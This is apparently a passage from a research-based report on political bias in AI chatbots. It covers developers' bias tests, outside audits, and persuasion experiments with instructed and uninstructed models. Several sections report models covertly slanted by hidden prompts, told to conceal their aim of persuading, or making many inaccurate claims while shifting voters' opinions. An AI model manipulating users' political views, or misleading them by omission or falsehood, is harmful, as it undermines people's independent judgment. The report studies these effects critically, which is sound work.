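Users can also ask for a slant. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from advancing in a mayoral primary. She asked Claude for well-regarded progressive sources and help with voting strategically. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. A scale that runs from Democratic to Republican does not measure this kind of influence, in which Claude picks a candidate within the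 political direction the voter has chosen. Such requests are uncommon. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that questions about whom or what to vote for make up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations.

### How OpenAI tests for slant

Developers also measure slant in their own products, and each company's test reflects its own idea of a good answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. In one question on border policy, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization". In another, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it does not use the military.

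A model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers on five kinds of fault:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias scores by about 30%. Faults were rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and more common on angry ones. Angry liberal questions pulled the answers away from objectivity more than angry conservative ones did, so the models may follow a user's slant more when the user is liberal.

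OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most of that traffic is not political. Aldahoul and colleagues found that 3.5% of conversations were political. If the same share of responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than 0.3% of political responses showed signs of bias. The judges in the replay labelled 19% of the original ChatGPT answers liberal or conservative.

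Newer models may explain part of that difference, but different definitions of slant probably explain more. OpenAI's grader checks for breaches of the company's own standard. The judges in the replay had to sort every answer into one of three groups, so a mild difference in emphasis could be enough for a political label. Neither figure directly measures how much slant a reader would notice.

### How Anthropic tests for slant

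Anthropic compares a model's answers to opposite requests. One prompt might ask for the case for a $15 minimum wage and the other for the case against. The company rates each pair of answers for even-handedness. In its example, a model that writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other would score poorly. Anthropic separately checks whether answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to answer.

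In the first published round, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, according to Fortune (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor.

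The most recent figure is an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's October post on the midterms, as reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run website. The website found no statement of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used, which model had graded them or how uncertain the score was. In its own test of 36 pairs, judges from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the confidence intervals extended as low as 82%, so the test could not confirm a score as high as 99%.

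The choice of grader affects the scores. For the 2025 round, Anthropic used Claude as the main grader and had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation between the two graders of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing views. The graders agreed least about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. Llama 4's low score may therefore depend partly on how strictly a grader treats such answers.

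A model can score highly for even-handedness and still lean to one side by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on Anthropic's test and had a net liberal lean of 14.8 points in the replay. The test shows that the model will argue either side about equally well when a user asks it to. Many of the replayed questions did not call for either side, which left the choice of emphasis to the model. A model could also pass the test while telling progressives and conservatives what each wanted to hear, provided it did so equally well for both.

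The companies also train their models to meet the standards they test. Anthropic calls even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate" Claude, and OpenAI built its evaluation for use in both testing and training. Scores should rise if the training works, but higher scores are weaker evidence about kinds of slant the tests leave out. Outside audits such as the replay and the Princeton study are useful partly because no developer trained a model to do well on them.

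### Products and versions

Most outside audits send questions through a programming interface, which lets software query a model directly. The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that the apps people use add system instructions, tools and memory. Even with memory off, the model often has access to the user's full name and approximate location. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the replayed questions without the neutrality instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt, its net lean of 14.8 points may overstate the lean Claude.ai users would have seen.

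Web search widens the gap, particularly for elections. When Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. The slant of these answers depends partly on which pages the search returns, and a test of the model alone cannot detect that effect. OpenAI's evaluation excluded answers that rely on web search.

Models also change faster than researchers can audit them, sometimes with no change of name. In the original ChatGPT answers that Aldahoul and colleagues collected, the judges rated about 75% of those from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as neutral, compared with 87% of those from the June version. Conservative answers fell from 8.2% to 1.9%, so the net liberal lean stayed about the same even though far fewer answers had any slant. GPT-4, which ChatGPT users could also choose at the time, had a net lean of only 2.1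 points, compared with 8.6 for the March version of GPT-3.5. Two people using ChatGPT that spring could therefore have seen quite different amounts of political slant.

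## Experiments in which the model is told what to argue

Persuasion experiments measure opinion change directly, which audits do not. Researchers ask people their opinion on an issue, have them talk for a few minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue one position, and then ask their opinion again. Aldahoul and colleagues did this in the steered arms of their experiment. Velez and colleagues, who also tested a covert assistant, did it in a single overt conversation.

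The standard design also includes a control group that has no persuasive conversation. People rarely give the same number twice on a 0-to-100 scale, and those who started near one end tend to drift back toward the middle. If people who talked with a chatbot move 11 points toward its side and the control group moves 2 points in the same direction, the conversation accounts for 9 points.

### How far people moved

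Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The models moved opinion toward the assigned side by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with that side.

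To test whether the conversation itself added anything, the team also had some participants read only a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models moved people 41% and 52% further, respectively. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. Hackenburg's team had a much larger sample, so it could better detect a gap of about 3 points.

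A month later, the team resurveyed people who had talked with GPT-4o. Among those who responded, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. A 9-point shift would therefore shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

Views of presidential candidates moved less, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Each then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the two in a respectful, fact-based way.

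The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, according to co-author Gabriela Czarnek, quoted in Science in Poland. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became slightly more favourable. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so the chatbots may have had less new information to give them.

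Lin's team estimated that the American effects were about four times those of traditional political advertisements, but the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with other participants. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared a campaign video with chatbots within one sample. Some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others talked with one of four chatbots arguing the same position. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20.3.

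The researchers planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a fault left the video blank. They instead took an estimate from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new sample, which gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is therefore more reliable. Even in that result, some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra time people spent with them, since a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

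In November 2025, the same researchers tested Grok 4 again alongside three newer models, with 6,157 people. Each model argued against the participant's existing view of the wage increase or the tuition policy. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who had no conversation. In the plain prompt, the researchers told the model only to persuade, and in the information prompt they told it to persuade with facts and evidence.

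| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive overall and Grok the least, and the models ranked in the same order on both issues. These figures measure how many people changed sides, so they are not directly comparable with the British average of 9.4 points.

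### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight prompts, each with a different persuasion strategy. With the simplest prompt, an instruction only to be persuasive, the models moved people 8.3 points. With an instruction to use facts and evidence, they moved people 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two strategies that work for human campaigners did worse than the simplest prompt: linking the issue to the listener's moral values, and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

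Strategies that produced more factual claims tended to persuade more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions. The link is plausible, but the correlation across the eight prompts was estimated imprecisely, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. A prompt that asks for more facts also changes other things about a reply.

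Post-training also made models more persuasive. When the team used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies, open models gained 2.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

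Developers' post-training made a larger difference than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the team believes the two are equal in scale. The team estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A routine update can therefore change how well a chatbot persuades, and outsiders cannot see which part of the update was responsible. Giving the models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added just 0.4 points.

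The more persuasive models and prompts also tended to be less accurate. Across the experiment, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt and 78% with the others. But the false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Lin's, said in a statement that AIhub published that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

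Combining the most effective models, prompts and training methods shifted opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. These conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate.

Chen and colleagues reused the wording of the information prompt in the American experiments and found no overall advantage over the plain prompt in either of two rounds. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5 (see table). The plain prompt asked for concise replies, while the information prompt did not and also told the model to hide its aim of persuading. The difference between the prompts' effects may therefore partly reflect the length of the replies or openness about that aim, rather than facts.

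They then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representatives, had the strongest positive association. GPT-5 did this most with the plain prompt, which could explain its unusually large effect. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree, so the persuasion may have come before the call to action. In one of the published conversations, the chatbot urges the person to act just after saying that the two are "on the same page".

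Facts clearly helped models persuade people in the British experiment, but for some models something else may matter more. The two teams tested different models on different populations, and the American experiments covered only two issues.

### Larger shifts toward the Democratic side

Every model in the table persuaded more people when it argued for the policy, which was the liberal position in both cases. Lin's pro-Harris chatbot also moved people who opposed its candidate further than the pro-Trump chatbot did. The models' default lean may have made them better advocates for the left even when they were instructed to argue for the right, but these results don't establish this.

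The design can't establish that, because the models made the two arguments to different people. Chen and colleagues had the models argue for the policies only to opponents and against them only to supporters. The opponents may have been easier to persuade. On the minimum wage, the margins of error are more than twice as wide for opponents as for supporters, which suggests there were far fewer opponents. People who hold a minority view within a mostly liberal sample may hold it less firmly than conservatives elsewhere do. The researchers also mention the choice of issues and possible selection bias among people who take online surveys.

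Lin's comparison has a similar weakness, since likely Trump voters and likely Harris voters differ in many ways besides the chatbot they talked with. The arguments may also have differed in quality. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute the errors to gaps in models' knowledge and describe the models as "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Pradhan and colleagues, however, found that models argued either side of a contested question at close to full strength. A better test of the explanation would randomly choose the side the chatbot argues to each participant, whatever their starting view, and compare liberal and conservative arguments among people with similar opinions.

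### A slant without an order to persuade

Two experiments are closer to ordinary use because nobody told the model to change anyone's mind. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers created the slant by adding hidden text before each message. They tried wordings such as "Respond as a far right US Republican", along with instructions to avoid giveaway words and give no opinions unless asked.

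In the first task, participants used the chatbot to learn about little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most treated it like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. Only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal model reduced support in both parties, and the conservative model increased it among Democrats. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support in both parties, and the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one.

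In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, got feedback from the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who worked with the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who worked with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

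The three versions used much the same persuasion techniques in the budget task but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative model talked more about security. The experiment therefore supports the idea that emphasis can change people's opinions even without an open attempt to persuade them.

The other experiment tested AI summaries in search results, which people may see without opening a chatbot. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that stressed either the benefits or the harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those shown a summary stressing benefits were 0.25 SD more favourable, and those shown one stressing harms were 0.27 SD less favourable.

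Summaries about harms also lowered people's support for related policies by 0.23 SD and their intention to act by 0.21 SD. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing a summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for summaries about harms. Summaries about benefits had a stronger effect on people who knew little about the topic or trusted AI more.

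These experiments do not test default lean, because the researchers chose the direction of the slant. They could make GPT-3.5 conservative as easily as liberal, or have a summary stress benefits or harms. The slant in the chatbot experiment was also much stronger than that of ordinary models. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral model took no position on 76% of the propositions, the conservative model on 6% and the liberal model on none. By contrast, when Aldahoul and colleagues replayed real users' questions to ordinary models, judges labelled most of the answers neutral.

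The neutral version of GPT-3.5 comes closest to an ordinary assistant. On the topics that liberals usually support, it moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left. But the researchers had instructed this version too, telling it to be neutral. They also had no group that learned about the topics without the chatbot. People may have become more favourable simply because they found out what the policies were, and an encyclopedia article could have had the same effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans had few party cues to guide them on such obscure topics.

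### Whether knowing about bias protects people

Fisher and colleagues found no sign that people discounted a slant they recognised. After the tasks, 54% of participants who had talked with a slanted model correctly identified it as biased, but their opinions and budgets had moved about as much as those of participants who missed the bias. People who rated their own knowledge of AI above average moved somewhat less in a few of the comparisons.

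This is weak evidence that awareness doesn't help. The sample was small, and the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation. Participants who happened to get especially slanted answers would have been more likely both to notice the bias and to change their minds, which could hide a protective effect of noticing it. A stronger test is to warn a random half of the participants before they start.

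*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports such a test on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

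Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning. The strongest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, and the milder one reduced it by 23%. The share of strong believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, reported a larger effect. They tested a warning that developers or users can prompt a model to persuade and that its answers may emphasise one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy and Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen other political questions. The warning reduced opinion change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%).

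The 48% figure averages percentage reductions across topics, and it depends on how the topics are weighted. In points, the pooled reduction was 2.1, while people without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points toward the model's side. That would make the reduction about a quarter, similar to the result for ChatGPT's supposed party bias. The two averages weight the topics differently, so a quarter is only a rough figure, but it suggests that "half" may be too high for the topics on which the model moved people furthest.

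Another limitation is that neither study had a group with no conversation, so both percentages may understate how much protection a warning gives. Some of the measured change would have happened anyway, as people with strong views drifted toward the middle. Suppose opinions move 10 points without a warning and 7 with one, a reduction of 30%. If 3 of the points in each group were drift, the conversation itself moved people 7 points without the warning and 4 with it, a reduction of 43%.

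The studies disagree more clearly about what a warning needs to contain. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the direction of the bias mattered. A message about bias that named no party left people significantly more open to persuasion than warnings about the opposing party did. In Orchinik and Rand's study, a general warning worked about as well as one that also disclosed which side the model would argue. But the two general messages were very different. DiGiuseppe and Robison's did little to protect people, and it mentioned that AI companies try to correct bias, which may have reassured them. Orchinik and Rand's raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation.

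Their conclusions about trust also differ. The warning about party bias reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD. The literacy warning had no significant effect on trust, but its interval allows for a fall of up to 2.35 points on a 100-point scale. If the standard deviation of trust were 25 points, 0.10 SD would be 2.5 points, so the two results may not be far apart.

Warnings can also make people resist information they would benefit from. In the experiment on economic beliefs, the model was correcting what economists regard as mistakes, and the warning made those corrections less effective. A useful warning would make people more sceptical of one-sided arguments than of accurate ones, but neither study tested whether its warning did this.

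None of the warnings removed the effect entirely. The participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and their views still shifted. The party-bias warning is the most relevant to default lean, because it described a slant from training data rather than a hidden instruction. But the model that people then talked with had been instructed to persuade them. Nobody can tell from this result how much a similar warning would weaken the influence of an unprompted lean, which might be so slight that people would have little to argue with.

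### What assigning the side leaves unknown

When researchers tell a model which side to argue and compare the result with a control group, they can measure how far the model shifts the opinions of people who talk to it. This is the effect that matters to a campaign, government or company that wants to use a chatbot to promote a position. The evidence that the effect is substantial is strong, since it comes from several countries, dozens of models and hundreds of issues. The evidence is weaker on how long the effect lasts and how many people would hold such a conversation without being paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may not choose to spend nine minutes on a dense political argument.

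The same design cannot show which way a model would push without instructions, because the instruction replaces whatever the model would have done. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots followed the instruction to persuade in every conversation, and in the second they did so with one exception, when Claude discussed both sides instead. A chatbot that normally favours a higher minimum wage could therefore give the same results as one with no lean if researchers told both to argue against raising it.

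## Experiments in which the model is given no side

A chatbot's default political lean can influence opinion only if people who talk with an ordinary chatbot end up closer to its side. The few experiments that don't assign the model a side differ in the other instructions researchers gave it and in the people they compared its users with. Both choices affect what the results mean.

### Five exchanges about Biden and Trump

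In May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still running for re-election, Potter and colleagues surveyed 935 registered US voters. Each voter split 100% between Biden and Donald Trump to show their preference. Then 695 explained their choice and discussed it over five exchanges with one of Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while the other 240 wrote down their thoughts on the candidates' policies. Everyone then split the 100% again.

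Among participants who talked with a model, Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. By the paper's counts, about four in five of them gave the same answer before and after, so the rise in the average came from larger shifts by a minority. For example, 58 of the 312 Trump supporters moved toward Biden, by an average of 16 points.

The team also counted each person as one vote for the candidate with the larger share. By this measure, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. That is more than the average shift because someone who moves from an even split to 60–40 for Biden has shifted by only 10 points but now counts as a full Biden vote. The table shows where the change came from.

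| Leaning before | People | Changes after the conversation | Change in Biden's lead (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 317 | 5 became neutral | −5 |
| Trump | 312 | 8 became neutral, 5 switched to Biden | +18 |
| Neutral | 66 | 16 moved to Biden, 2 to Trump | +14 |

Biden's lead grew by 27 votes, or 3.9 points. About half the gain came from the neutral group, which had only 66 members. If six fewer of them had moved to Biden, the lead would have grown by 3 points. But the result doesn't depend on people who moved by a point or two. When the team counted everyone between 40% and 60% as undecided, the lead still grew by 3.4 points.

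Biden's share rose from 8.1% to 10.6% among Trump supporters and stayed at 93.1% among Biden supporters. A balanced conversation might have pulled both groups toward the middle, but a shift in only one group is what one would expect from models that favoured Biden, as these did. When the team had Claude 3 Opus rate the replies, it scored all three models, including itself, as pro-Biden on average, even in conversations with Trump supporters.

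In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Potter and colleagues highlight that about 20% of Trump supporters reduced their support. That figure leaves out the 15 who moved the other way, and some people change their answers when asked the same question again. The comparison with the control group accounts for both. Relative to that group, and adjusting for people's initial answers, GPT-4 Turbo raised Biden's share by 2.3 points, Claude 3 Opus by 1.7 and Llama 3 by 1.5. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so all three are above zero but none is precise.

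### Whether the lean caused the shift

The results do not support the idea that the models' lean caused the shift, since the most pro-Biden model should then have moved people furthest. Llama 3 was the most pro-Biden in its replies and had the smallest estimated effect, while GPT-4 Turbo was the least pro-Biden and had the largest. The differences between the models are too small to show that a stronger lean leads to a smaller effect.

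The expected pattern did appear among neutral participants, of whom there were about 22 per model. Those who talked with Llama 3 ended at 57.0% for Biden and those who talked with Claude at 52.6%, while GPT-4 Turbo produced no significant change. Across the neutral group, more pro-Biden replies correlated with larger shifts (0.37). But the shifts could have influenced the replies, because a model responds to what the user writes, and a person already warming to Biden may have received more favorable replies about him.

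Among Trump supporters, the strength of the lean was not significantly related to the size of the shift. An obvious lean may put opponents off. One participant complained, "Your AI sounded like a democrat", and others said they had shifted because the model seemed fair.

Ratings of both candidates rose, which also suggests that the models did more than push people toward one side. On a ten-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.64 to 3.92 for Biden and from 3.73 to 3.85 for Trump, while neither changed significantly in the control group. The models had said positive things about both men, and people may have responded partly to hearing more about each.

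Comparison with the control group cannot separate these explanations. Its members wrote about the economy, healthcare, immigration and foreign policy, but nobody replied to them or told them anything new. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of the model's lean, new information and a courteous conversation. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which aspect of the conversations influenced people.

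The dates of data collection weaken the comparison further. A randomised experiment assigns people to groups by chance, but here the date determined whether most participants talked with a model at all, and only the choice of model was random. Potter and colleagues collected 300 of their 750 conversations on May 17–19 and the other 450 on June 21. They collected 200 of the 250 control responses on June 6–7 and only 50 on June 21. Removing poor-quality data reduced the totals to 695 conversations and 240 control responses.

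This problem is less serious because the two groups had similar demographics and starting views. The study also measured change within one sitting, so news that broke between the rounds could not have directly caused that change. But people who sign up on different days may differ in how firmly they hold their views. Using only the June 21 data would avoid the problem, but 50 people are too few to detect a two-point shift reliably.

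### How much the prompt left to the model

The system prompt instructed the model to give its own opinions in every reply, lead the discussion, and keep it on a subjective comparison of Biden and Trump. In one published conversation, a participant called Biden too passive. Claude answered that Biden's more measured approach "may be what the country needs to heal and move forward", though it also credited Trump with a strong economy before the pandemic.

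Nobody told Claude to prefer Biden's style, but requiring it to give opinions made the conversations more like open advocacy than ordinary use. The effects were also closer in size to those of instructed persuasion than one might expect. Trump supporters moved 2.5 points toward Biden, while Lin's pro-Harris chatbot, which was instructed to persuade, moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a different measure. Potter and colleagues tested only one prompt and say that other wordings might strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect.

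*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with a much simpler prompt. People in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In the unsteered condition, the prompt contained only a statement that the other person wanted to discuss this question and instructions to keep replies short and the conversation going. A control group instead recorded a brief statement of their own views. The 616 people in the final sample answered on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far").

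The unsteered conversations moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough", relative to the control group (about 0.14 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 points). The shift was larger among people who initially thought feminism had gone too far. A model can therefore move opinion to the left on at least one topic without being instructed to share its views. Aldahoul and colleagues used a similarly light unsteered prompt and found no reliable shift on other topics.

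For comparison with the unsteered shift, the researchers told the model in two steered conditions to support one position and maintain it "if tenable", without instructing it to persuade. It moved people 0.96 points when it supported "not far enough" and 0.38 points the other way when it supported "too far". Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argues better for positions that match its own tendencies. An AI judge's ratings of the transcripts fit this explanation. The model changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55% of conversations when it defended "too far", compared with 21–27% in the other two conditions.

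Compared with an unsteered conversation, the instruction to support "not far enough" moved people 0.59 points further toward that view, and the instruction to support "too far" moved them 0.75 points the other way. The two instructions had effects of similar size, and the asymmetry arises because even an unsteered conversation moved people toward "not far enough". Discussing feminism might have that effect whoever the partner is. The paper also notes that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

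The study has other weaknesses as a test of default lean. The team did not separately measure GPT-4o's lean on this question, and inferred it partly from the direction in which people moved. Feminism carries strong progressive norms, so some participants may have given a more socially approved answer after a long conversation about it. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check are missing from the final sample, many because of technical problems with the voice application.

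### Movement in no particular direction

The largest of these experiments also gave the models the least instruction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and covered 12 topics and 65 policy proposals, such as a wealth tax, photo identification for voters and faster expansion of solar power. Half of the topics concerned chatbots themselves, including how humanlike they should be. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. For these discussions, the system prompt contained only an instruction not to reveal the model's name or company.

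The researchers encouraged participants to explore their own views and gave them an editable opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. A quarter of the sample formed a control group that chatted about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said the chatbot had changed their views.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the average person's answer moved by 0.94 points on the US political proposals and by 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. The first figure equals 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, the same number that Hackenburg and colleagues reported for models instructed to persuade. But Hackenburg's figure is a net shift toward the assigned side, while Hewitt and colleagues averaged the size of each person's change in either direction. When they compare their results with Hackenburg's, Hewitt and colleagues describe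 the shifts in their own study as modest.

In a hypothetical example, ten people discuss a wealth tax with a chatbot that leans in favour of it. If five move up a point and five move down a point, the average change per person, ignoring direction, is 1 point, but average support stays the same. If all ten move down a point, average support falls by 1 point, against the chatbot's lean. Opinion has moved toward the lean only if average support rises. The average change per person can be large whether support rises, falls or stays the same, and some of that change occurs because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

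*DeliberationBench* compares users' changes in opinion with the results of earlier citizen deliberations. It is evidence that conversations change opinions when the model is given no side. It does not test whether users moved closer to each model's own position on the proposals, so it leaves open whether a model's default lean determines the direction of the change.

The models' effects on opinion were also very similar. The researchers tested for differences between models on each of the 12 topics. Only the test on emission targets gave a significant result, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, people rated DeepSeek's replies as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5's lower on most measures.

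The models may still have had a lean to pass on. Audits find that most models lean the same way, and six models with a similar lean would have similar effects. Small differences could also have gone undetected, because with six models and 12 topics, each combination had about 43 policy conversations.

### Agreement with deliberative polls

Hewitt and colleagues wanted a standard for good influence that did not require people to agree on which opinions are right. They chose deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. The 65 proposals came from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023.

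For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after chatbot conversations with the average change in the earlier poll. Proposals that gained support in one tended to gain it in the other, both for the US political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). This pattern did not appear after the travel conversations, so the topic mattered. The correlation also held within groups defined by party and by starting opinion. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that the models' influence appears broadly desirable.

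The correlation supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. A correlation shows whether two sets of changes rise and fall together, but it doesn't measure how large they are. Suppose deliberation raised support for a wealth tax by 0.2 points and for nuclear power by 0.1, and lowered support for voter identification by 0.2. If a chatbot moved each opinion three times as far, its effects would correlate perfectly with the poll's, even though two-thirds of the movement went beyond what deliberation produced.

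The models' lean alone could also produce the correlation. If deliberation raised support for solar power and the models favoured it too, a chatbot that pushed its own view would move people the same way as one that informed them. The researchers would have to account for each model's position to distinguish the two kinds of chatbot. *DeliberationBench* could detect a chatbot that pushed against the results of deliberation, but it has difficulty detecting one whose lean happens to match them.

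One clear difference from deliberation was that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that chatbots agree with users more readily than someone from the other party would. The gap would also stay the same if a political lean in the chatbots moved both parties equally far in one direction.

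Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their standard. Someone has to choose the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and that choice cannot be perfectly neutral. Older polls go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. A chatbot may also give people better information than a poll did and so move them the opposite way for good reason. The researchers therefore advise against training models to match the polls.

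### Informing people and pulling them toward a lean

Learning facts can change political opinions too. A person is informed when they change their mind because of relevant facts that a fair search of other sources would also have turned up. A model pulls them toward its lean when the change depends on what the model included or stressed, so that a model with another lean would have moved them to a different view. Surveys taken before and after a conversation can show the same change in both cases.

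For example, keeping someone in prison in Britain costs about as much as sending a pupil to Eton, an expensive private school, which might make a reader doubt the value of long sentences. Nearly 1,000 knife offences also take place in the country every week, which might make the same reader want more long sentences. A model that changes the reader's mind by giving both facts has informed them, but one that regularly gives only the first pulls people to the left without saying anything false.

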